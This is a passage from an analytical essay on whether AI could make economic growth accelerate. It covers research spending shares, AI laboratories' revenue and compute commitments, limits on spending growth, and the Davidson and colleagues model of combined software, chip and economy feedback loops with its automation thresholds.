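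Faster research contributes very little to any of these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does, which is about 32 per cent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Their value of r is about 0.35, which implies that technology would eventually be 10 per cent above its path without AI. Most of that gain takes decades, and technology is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2030.

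This is probably an underestimate. The model ties research effort to GDP, which amounts to assuming that AI helps research only as much as it helps the average industry, even though research involves an unusual amount of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues also leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer made a similar criticism.

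According to the same page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The economic model takes AI's improvement as given and calculates its effects. A technological loop could therefore produce the very capable AI in the scenario, but the 15 per cent growth comes almost entirely from firms using that AI for existing work, not from a loop in which faster discovery keeps raising output. Since the model stops in 2030, it doesn't show whether growth would remain high once most firms had adopted AI.

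### What productivity statistics can show

An effect of AI on the whole economy is still hard to find. Messer (2026) writes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that productivity data do not show an AI boom and will not until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. This is an opinion, but company surveys also suggest adoption is at an early stage. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites figures showing that most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, while about a third had begun to use it on a larger scale.

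GDP is also a poor early indicator. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge spending on equipment, while understating wider productivity gains. Companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense instead of an investment. A rise in GDP during a boom in data-centre construction is therefore weak evidence that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

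An activity can grow extremely fast and still barely raise total output while it is small. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada finds that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000 per cent a year. An activity that made up 0.01 per cent of GDP and grew at that rate would add only 0.2 per cent to GDP in its first year. A second year at the same rate would add about 4 per cent.

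Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's small effect on the labour market so far could mean that it will stay modest, or that an extreme change has only just begun. Their scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027.

### Delays between discovery and use

Earlier technologies took decades to affect growth. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts the delay at about 40 years for electricity and notes that computers did not show up in productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. A long delay could precede either a temporary or a lasting effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, because a technology that improves research could keep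 raising growth after everyone has adopted it.

Drug development shows why faster discovery may take years to affect the economy. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. As of July 2026, American regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

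Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that trials could take just one year once AI designs better drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes this. In a passage quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), it points out that companies have to recruit patients at many sites and satisfy unclear regulations. The cost of trials can deter investors even when laboratory tests predict a drug's effects well, as with osteoporosis. AI also needs data from early human studies to learn to design better drugs, so slow trials delay discovery as well as approval.

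Suppose AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, but trials still take eight years and 90 per cent of drugs still fail, as some sceptics quoted by Axios expect. Patients get no extra drugs for eight years. After that, approvals can rise tenfold, but only if companies have also been running ten times as many trials. The delay is much shorter for software, because a company can start using a better program within days.

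### Whether growth accelerates, and when

Some of the forecasts that seem to conflict concern different periods or growth rates.

| Source | Growth per year | Period | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | Above 10%, rich economies | Next 10 to 15 years | Extremely unlikely |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Above 30%, world | By 2100 | About even odds |
| Charles Jones | Above 5%, United States | Over decades | Possible if AI automates almost every weak link |
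| Korinek and colleagues | 15%, United States | By 2030 | A scenario with no probability |

Someone who expects slow adoption until the 2040s and rapid acceleration later could agree with Moll and Imas as well as with Erdil and Besiroglu. Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Jones, who joined Anthropic after completing his paper, likewise says that weak links slow AI's effect but don't remove it.

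The disagreement about whether growth will ever accelerate depends mainly on what remains scarce once AI is very capable. In Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + b falls below one if b is less than 0.68. That could happen if fixed resources such as land severely limited production. People might also insist on buying many things from other people, so that much of the economy was never automated. Better AI would not remove either limit. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting beliefs, and that they stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground.

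Slow adoption and testing mostly affect the timing of economic gains, but long delays also limit how fast an economic loop can accelerate, just as long development cycles do in Burtsev's model. If the effect of an improvement grows 1.2-fold with each pass through the loop and each pass takes ten years, the effect doubles in about 38 years. If better AI reached customers and paid for new chips within one year, the effect would double in less than four years.

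## Whether research takes a larger share of output

Higher output speeds up research only if some of it pays for research. Research spending can grow because research keeps the same share of a larger economy, or because its share rises. Both count as reinvestment, but only the first can continue indefinitely, because the share has to stop rising before it reaches 100 per cent.

### A constant share and a rising share

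Once machines do research, a constant research share is enough to close the economic loop. Suppose a country keeps spending 3 per cent of its output on research. If its output per person doubles, its research budget doubles too. When people do the research, most of the extra money goes into pay because wages also roughly double, so the number of researchers barely changes. The price of a machine doesn't have to rise with wages, so when machines do the research, twice the budget buys about twice as much research.

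The growth of research effort is approximately:

growth of research effort = growth of output + growth of the research share − growth of input prices

If output grows by 3 per cent a year, the research share grows by 2 per cent, and the prices of research inputs fall by 10 per cent, research effort grows by about 15 per cent a year.

Falling prices matter a great deal in AI. Import AI reports that American AI computing capacity has grown by more than 200 per cent a year, faster than spending, because newer chips are more efficient. The price of useful work may be falling even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that no standard price index fits AI research, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and researchers' wages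 do not. Outsiders therefore can't convert a company's research budget into research effort with much confidence.

Suppose the research share rises tenfold and stays there. This has a one-time effect on the level of technology. If r is 0.32, technology eventually reaches 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times the level it would otherwise have reached. If r is 1, the multiple is ten.

These figures leave out the extra research that a richer economy pays for. If machines do all the research and output grows in proportion to technology, the exponent becomes r/(1−r). At r = 0.32, the eventual gain is then about threefold instead of 2.1-fold. When r is exactly 1, the loop no longer fades, so the larger share permanently raises the growth rate of technology.

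A larger share of output for research speeds up progress but cannot make a fading loop accelerate. Extra staff or chips have the same effect in Burtsev's model.

### Why companies might spend more or less

A company gains from doing more research as long as an extra dollar spent on it earns more than a dollar spent elsewhere. If AI makes each research dollar produce more discoveries, the best budget may be larger, but it could also be smaller, since a company that wants a fixed number of improvements can get them for less. So far, cheaper computing has led companies to spend more on it in total. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes computing costs as plummeting while usage rises even faster.

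Automation also makes it easier to spend a large budget well. A company that tries to double its research staff in a year has to compete for scarce specialists, but it can run more copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips. Once AI can do research, Trammell and Korinek expect capital to pour into it for a time. They think this investment has a lot of room to grow, because spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2 per cent of American GDP in 2024.

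But companies capture only part of what their discoveries are worth. Rivals learn from published work and released products, and customers often value a product at far more than its price. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that the benefit to users of AI chatbots substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. A company compares the cost of research with its own expected profit, so it may spend much less on research than would be best for society.

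Fear of being overtaken can raise or lower research spending. Investors may hold back if they expect a rival to release a better AI model within months. Trammell and Korinek describe an economic model by Aghion and colleagues in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Faster progress in that stage shortens the time investors in the other stage have to earn profits, so investment falls and partial automation slows growth.

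AI companies currently seem more worried about falling behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's public share offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company's core plan is to close the research loop, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A company in that position may keep increasing its research budget even when the expected profit is low, because it could lose the whole business if it cut the budget. But it can keep doing this only while someone provides the money.

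### Whether people would stop saving

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, but high returns on AI investment would reward saving. Automation would also move income from workers to the owners of capital, who now save a larger share of their income than workers do. Trammell and Korinek cite other models in which retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it soon, so moving income to capital owners would lower saving.

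Trammell and Korinek argue that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines could do all the work of producing goods and technology kept improving. They start from a standard equation for how people divide their spending between the present and the future:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. If impatience is 1 per cent a year and η is 2, people choose to have their consumption grow by 2 per cent a year when the return is 5 per cent, and by 12 per cent a year when the return is 25 per cent.

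In this model, the return on capital depends on how many new machines a machine can build in a year, so it keeps rising as technology improves. People therefore choose ever faster growth in consumption, which requires them to keep investing much of what they produce. At very high returns, the equation implies that they save about 1/η of output, or half of it when η is 2. The argument fails if η rises quickly and without limit as people get richer, because they would then hardly be willing to delay consumption even for enormous returns.

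The argument concerns total saving, so it doesn't show how much would go to research. Savers could put all their money into machines for making goods. The argument is also about an economy with automated production, so it applies less to the next few years, when people will still do most of the work.

Many growth models leave these questions out by assuming a fixed rate of investment. In their version of the economic loop, for example, Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment in computing power and data rises in proportion to output. Epoch AI's GATE model instead has a planner who divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips and AI research, to make people as well off as possible over time. If the expected returns to AI are high, the planner invests heavily before output has risen. This is more realistic than a fixed rate when investors are betting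 on future AI, but real investors can misjudge the returns and may be unable to borrow enough to act on their beliefs.

### How national research spending has changed

Research's share of output has grown slowly in the past. According to the National Science Foundation, American spending on research and development was about 1.4 per cent of GDP in 1953 and 2.8 per cent in 1964, during the space race. It fell to a little over 2 per cent in the late 1970s, then rose to roughly 3.5 per cent by the early 2020s. Most of the first rise came from government spending, and the later one came from business spending.

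Research's share of GDP grew about 2.5-fold in 70 years, or 1.3 per cent a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 175 years and bring the share to 35 per cent. Even spending the country's entire output on research would make the share only 29 times as large as it is now. With r at 0.32 and no feedback from output, that increase would eventually make technology just under three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

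AI research has much more room to grow because it starts from a far smaller share of output. A rise from 0.1 to 3 per cent would be a 30-fold increase. Estimates of r for AI software are also much higher than 0.32, although they are very uncertain. At an r of 1, a 30-fold increase in effort would make software 30 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

### What AI laboratories spend

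AI companies have raised their spending far faster than any country has. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing power has been roughly tripling each year, and Epoch AI puts the company's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

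Companies use some of this computing power to serve customers and the rest for research. Most research computing goes to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a company that spends $1 billion on a final run spends another $9 billion on computing for other research, so the cost of the final run understates how much the company is reinvesting.

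Epoch AI found that final runs also accounted for a minority of research computing at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and be able to spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle how much a company gains by copying others.

The table compares the companies' revenue with their total costs, including the cost of serving customers.

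| Company and period | Revenue | Costs | Costs divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 1.0 |

The OpenAI figures come from leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes. The 2025 figures for Anthropic are based on company projections that Epoch AI describes as optimistic. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

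Anthropic's costs fell from more than twice its revenue to about the same as its revenue. Yet its yearly rate of spending rose about sevenfold, because revenue grew so quickly. This is why a company's research share can move in the opposite direction from the economy's:

company's research ÷ GDP = (company's research ÷ its revenue) × (its revenue ÷ GDP)

If a company halves the share of revenue it spends on research while its revenue grows tenfold relative to GDP, its research spending becomes five times as large relative to GDP. The whole economy's research share rises by less if the money comes from other research. In *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, Ma (2025) reports economist Neil Dutta's warning that the rush to invest in AI could slow other industries. If AI companies hired chemists away from drug companies, for example, AI research would grow while total research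 effort stayed about the same.

### Investors' money and customers' money

Revenue has grown fast enough to make the company-level loop plausible. Epoch AI found earlier that after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year before. But its quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million.

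However, Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories have funded their growth mainly with outside investment rather than current revenue. In 2025, OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion. Investors fund the laboratories because they expect future AI to be profitable, so research can expand long before better AI has raised output. It can also stop expanding if investors change their minds, even if the research is going well.

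Anthropic's position in 2026 is more mixed. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to the high price of computing power under short-term contracts. It had also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

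The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of what Anthropic spent. Most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes had become more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

The commitments in the filing matter more for future research. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in additional payments for computing power. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic would need hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup such spending.

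The total covers computing power for customers as well as for research, so only part of it counts as reinvestment. Anthropic will owe much of this money even if its revenue is lower than expected, which limits its choices. It could then move chips from customers to research, which would speed up discovery but reduce revenue further, or from research to customers, which would slow its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate computing power, which would let outsiders see such a shift.

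When share prices fall, raising new money becomes harder because a company has to give up more of its ownership for the same amount. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). If investors became more cautious, Anthropic would probably not have to cut research at once. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts its commitments due within twelve months at $70 billion, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Companies with smaller reserves could be in trouble sooner.

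The fall shows that the financial part of the loop can weaken within weeks, but it is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research. It also need not lead to a wider financial crisis. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, has seen little sign that the financing of AI investment is fragile enough to affect the whole economy.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending cannot grow faster than output forever. Cunningham and colleagues call reaching this limit "running out of GDP", after the title of a forthcoming paper by their co-author Basil Halperin.

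Clawdbytes (2026), summarizing an analysis by Epoch AI, reports that yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, which is nearly 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of American output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. To keep computing power growing fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year.

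The table shows how long such growth could continue if world output grew by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. For research alone, spending is assumed to start at 0.1 per cent of world output, a little more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending on computing power in late 2026.

| Spending | Years to 10% of world output | Years to 25% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI capital spending, growing 70% a year | 4.8 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
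| All AI capital spending, doubling every year | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| AI research, growing 70% a year | 9.6 | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| AI research, tripling every year | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The world now invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. Spending would therefore have to slow well before the last column, and probably before the middle one. Research starts from a share a tenth as large, but if its budget triples every year, the lower starting point gives it only about two extra years of growth.

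Faster economic growth would only slightly delay the point at which spending reaches the limit set by world output. If AI raised the growth of world output from 5 to 15 per cent a year, capital spending growing by 70 per cent a year would equal all of world output after about 12 years instead of 10. Output would have to grow as fast as spending to remove the limit altogether.

The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the AI industry's total for a while, because most of that total probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Suppose the laboratories use a third of the total. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they will be using all of it after about two and a half years. From then on, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total.

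Such calculations have long made the boom look unsustainable. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolated past growth in the cost of training a single model to nearly $6 trillion by 2035, which it called implausible. In September 2025, Deutsche Bank thought it "highly unlikely" that technology spending would keep rising as steeply, as Edwards (2025) reports in *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'*. Spending has kept growing very quickly since then. A ceiling shows that such growth must end within about a decade, but it is little help in predicting whether it will end next year.

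Local opposition may limit data-centre construction before a lack of money does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years, which is small compared with capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in computing power would do to AI progress. They use METR's time horizon and derive this relation:

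growth of the time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here k is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 per cent more computing power for training. The factor 1 + r appears because more computing power allows both larger training runs and more experiments that improve the software. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend they used, so the dates may be too late, but slower spending growth could still cause a long delay.

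Their calculation assumes that computing power is the only input that limits software research. This rules out an acceleration in which AI researchers improve software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI labour can make up for some of the missing computing power, software could keep improving quickly after spending reaches its ceiling.

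## The combined loop through software, chips and the wider economy

Each of the loops described so far might fade if it ran alone, but in a real economy they would run together. Companies would improve their software, design better chips and buy more of them at the same time, and each change would speed up the others. Davidson and colleagues built their full model to find out whether loops too weak to accelerate alone could do so together. In their main calibration, the combined loops could accelerate once AI had taken over about 13 per cent of the work people now do in every part of the economy.

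### Once round the loop

The model has a sector that produces goods and services, and separate research sectors for AI software, for chips and for all other technology. What ties them together is AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do:

AI labour = S · H · K

S is the efficiency of AI software, H is the computing power per dollar of chips, and K is the stock of chips, measured in dollars. Doubling any one of them doubles AI labour.

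Suppose AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Some of the extra labour works in each sector, where AI does a share f of what people used to do:

- In software research, effort rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually becomes f_S · r_S per cent more efficient.
- In chip research, effort rises by f_H per cent, and chips eventually become f_H · r_H per cent better.
- In all other research, TFP eventually rises by f_A · r_A per cent. Output rises by more, f_A · r_A ÷ (1−α) per cent, because a richer economy also builds more machines.
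- In goods production, output rises by f_Y per cent once investment has caught up.

If the economy always spends the same fraction of its output on chips, 1 per cent more output buys 1 per cent more chips. All four effects therefore raise AI labour again, and their sum is the size of the second rise. Growth becomes explosive if the second rise is larger than the first:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A ÷ (1−α) > 1

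The left side measures the strength of the loop. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, the effect of an improvement dies away if the strength is below one and grows with every pass if it is above one. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the same condition in terms of money: growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

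### How two fading fields can accelerate together

Adding up the effects makes it hard to see why a combination can succeed where its parts fail. The reason is clearer in a simpler case with only software and chip research, a fixed number of people and a fixed budget for chips.

Progress in each field makes further progress in that field harder but supplies more AI labour to the other. Write a for the strength of the spillover from chips to software, and c for the spillover from software to chips. Write b and d for the difficulty that remains in software and chip research after each field's own contribution to AI labour. Then:

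growth rate of S ∝ H^a · S^(−b)

growth rate of H ∝ S^c · H^(−d)

When b and d are both above zero, each field would slow down if the other stopped advancing. Together they accelerate if the product of the spillovers, a · c, is greater than the product of the difficulties, b · d. One strong spillover can make up for a weak one, but if either is zero, the other cannot sustain acceleration, because the field that provides the help gets none in return.

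Suppose AI does 17 per cent of the research in both fields. With λ at one, both spillovers are 0.17. If β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, the remaining difficulties are 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 and 0.2 − 0.17 = 0.03. The product of the spillovers, 0.029, exceeds the product of the difficulties, 0.025, so growth explodes, even though software research alone would fall far short of accelerating and chip research alone would fall just short. At 15 per cent the products are 0.023 and 0.043, so growth in both fields fades.

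### How much automation the model requires

Davidson and colleagues set r at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, using the estimates for chips and the whole economy by Bloom and colleagues. With a labour share of 0.6, the condition becomes:

f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A > 1

Chip research has by far the largest weight. The table shows how much of people's work AI would have to take over in different parts of the economy to reach the threshold.

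| Where AI takes over work | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 39% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Goods production only | 100% |
| General research only | Not enough even at 100% |

Full automation of software research reaches a strength of exactly one. Software would then keep speeding up for as long as people kept producing better and more numerous chips, but it would not reach infinity at any finite date. Adding 5 per cent automation in the other three sectors raises the strength to:

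1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53) ≈ 1.33

The bottom of the table matches Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but automating research might not. Chip research is the exception because it has high returns and produces an input to AI labour.

According to the general-audience article, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production. But by the condition above, it does five times as much as automating a task in goods production, and a little over nine times as much as automating one in general research.

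These shares are lower than the figures in public debate about automation might suggest. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. If that were true of all AI software research, and if completed work corresponded to tasks in the model, this automation would contribute 0.26 to the strength of the loop. To meet the condition, AI would still have to take over about 11 per cent of the work in every other sector, including robotics-heavy ones such as construction and care, or 15 per cent of chip research alone.

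### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long the model takes to reach a singularity, the date at which its quantities become infinite.

| What AI takes over | Strength of the loop | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of work everywhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% of work everywhere | 1.51 | 9 |
| All software research and 5% of other work | 1.33 | About 6 |

The strength of the loop determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends heavily on which sector starts out fastest. The case with the strongest loop is not the quickest, probably because software already improves much faster than anything else in the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. If AI does all the software research and r is one, this pace holds steady on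 a fixed stock of chips and rises whenever the stock grows. If AI instead takes over an equal share of everything, about two thirds of the loop's strength comes from chip research and only about 13 per cent from software research.

The six-year figure is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. In the simulation, AI takes over its share of the work all at once, and the share then stays fixed. The sudden jump brings the date forward, since laboratories and firms would need years to automate that much. Keeping the share fixed pushes the date back, because AI that improved as fast as the model predicts would presumably learn to do more tasks.

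The simulation also uses investment rates of 41 and 25 per cent, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Lower rates would delay the singularity but not prevent it. The condition for a singularity doesn't depend on the investment rate, because when output rises by 1 per cent, spending any constant fraction of it on chips buys 1 per cent more of them. This holds only while factories can meet the extra demand without raising the price of chips.

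The thresholds are low mainly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution, θ, of one. Under this assumption, the 87 per cent of tasks that people still do at the threshold never become a bottleneck, however much AI labour the economy accumulates. With θ below one, automating the same 13 per cent of tasks would raise growth only temporarily, and an explosion would depend on how fast AI took over further tasks. Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a lower bound on the automation needed for explosive growth at these values of r.

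The six-year figure also leaves out delays, because the model's equations let every improvement feed back into research at once. Ord points out that improving the software tools around an AI model takes seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. A six-year run to infinity would end before chipmakers had replaced that process. Some gains in chip design come much sooner, but a loop that depends mainly on chips is likely to be slower than the simulation.

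If passes through the loop stop getting shorter, Ord expects accelerating growth to give way to steady exponential growth at a much higher rate than before, and later to a plateau. An economy on that path could look just like the simulated one for its first few years.

### Whether chip research can keep its high returns

The value of 5 for chips comes from half a century in which manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, which they cannot do indefinitely. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate what r would be for future AI systems that design chips. They describe the paper as a rough research note, and each step is an approximation.

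They start from an r of about 5, measured by the computing power a dollar buys and counting all inputs to chip research. AI can replace only the thinking, and if that makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, r falls to about 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips let a company train more capable models as well as run more copies. Since easy improvements run out over time, they reduce it to about 4. They would lower it further to allow for some experts' belief that the current type of chip is approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect it to be comfortably above one.

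The doubling is the most important step. The condition for the combined loop counts the quantity of AI labour but not gains in capability, so it is more cautious to use a figure without the doubling there, which would be about 2. The table shows how the thresholds change as r for chips falls.

| r for chip research | Automation needed everywhere | Needed in software and chip research only | Strength with all software research and 5% of other work |
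|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 1.18 |
| 0 (chips stop improving) | 39% | 100% | 1.08 |

Physical limits could therefore triple the amount of general automation required. They matter much less if software research is fully automated. In that case, the loop stays above the threshold even if chips never improve again, because economic output can still pay for more of them.

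Ord distinguishes the best possible silicon chip from the best computer that physics allows, which could be far better. But switching to a different kind of hardware tends to take decades, and the data behind the estimate of 5 include no such switch. This suggests that chip research could contribute a great deal to the loop for some time, but nobody knows how many more doublings remain.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent from the software loop alone, 75 per cent from software and chip design together, and 90 per cent if AI and robots also built the chips. These are judgements about technology and leave out regulation and deliberate delay. The odds rise because r adds up across the loops, as in the condition above. They rise less than they would if the loops were independent, because some uncertainties affect every loop. For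 example, if extra intelligence did not help much with research, every loop would be weaker. This shared uncertainty makes both very rapid acceleration and no acceleration more likely than separate estimates for each loop would imply.

### What the software estimate decides

Fully automated software research contributes 1 of the loop's strength of 1.33 in the six-year case, so the result depends far more on r for software than on r for chips. If r for software is 0.8, the strength drops to 1.13. If it is below about 0.67, the loop fades. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, extends well below and well above 0.67.

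Experiments' need for computing power could push r below that level. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, an r of 1 falls to 0.33 when the supply of chips is fixed. If 0.33 is put directly into the condition, AI would also have to take over about 10 per cent of the work in all the other sectors, rather than any small amount.

That calculation understates the strength of the combined loop, however, because here the chips are not fixed. Better chips and higher output provide more computing power for both experiments and AI researchers. Suppose computing power rises by 1 per cent. Software research effort rises by 1 per cent directly, which makes software 1 per cent more efficient. More efficient software supplies more AI researchers, who have a weight of one third in research effort, so software improves by a further third of a per cent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total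 of 1.5 per cent. AI labour benefits from both the computing power and the software, so it rises by 2.5 per cent.

In the other sectors, each 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises computing power by 6.53 × f per cent, where f is the share of work AI does there. The loop reaches the threshold when 2.5 × 6.53 × f equals one, so f must be about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the loop would fall just short. A shortage of chips for experiments is perhaps the most serious objection to a loop that runs on software alone, but it becomes a modest obstacle once the loop also includes output and chip research. Unlike the software loop, however, the combined loop has to wait for factories.

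### Whether TFP counts the same progress twice

The model has separate terms for chips, software and general technology, but the estimate of 0.32 for general research is based on TFP in the whole economy. If better computers caused some of that TFP growth, the condition counts their contribution twice.

Economists disagree about how growth accounting should treat better computers. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like having two old ones or like giving its user more hours in the day. Much of the literature takes the first view and uses the falling, quality-adjusted price of computers to measure how fast capital improves. Much of the gain to firms that use computers is then counted as additional capital rather than as growth in their TFP.

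Jones and Tonetti instead treat a better computer as a machine that has become more productive at the tasks computers already do, and they count this gain as part of TFP growth. They estimate that such gains across all machines explain essentially all TFP growth in American private business since 1950. Everything else, including improvements in how well people do their own tasks, contributed about −0.1 per cent a year. This suggests that the overlap is real, but it doesn't show how much of TFP growth came from chips and software, because the machines also include tractors and machine tools.

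The overlap has little effect on the result because general research has a small weight. Leaving out general research would raise the uniform threshold only from 13.3 to 14.3 per cent and lower the strength of the loop in the six-year case from 1.33 to 1.30.

### Why growth has not already exploded

The low thresholds seem hard to reconcile with TFP growth, which has slowed somewhat since the 1930s. Machines have long done part of research. Chip designers, for example, rely on computers to lay out and test circuits that nobody could draw by hand. If computers already did a fifth of chip research, or a little over 15 per cent of all research, the condition would seem to imply that growth is already on its way to infinity.

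Part of the answer is that the condition counts only tasks that people still do, and that the historical estimates of r leave out what computers have contributed. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by graduates' wages, which misses the fact that a dollar buys far more computing each year. By their figures, research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, which gives an r of 5. If computers did a fifth of the research and became 35 per cent better every year, they added another 7 percentage points, so true effort grew by about 14 per cent a year. The same growth in density then implies an r of only 2.5.

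If computers do a fifth of the work and r is 2.5, they contribute 0.5 to the strength of the loop, well below the threshold of one. This resolves the puzzle but also weakens the forecast. For chip research to pass the threshold by itself, machines would have to do about 40 per cent of it, including what they already do, rather than automate 20 per cent of the remaining work. The fifth is only an example, and nobody has a good estimate of the true share.

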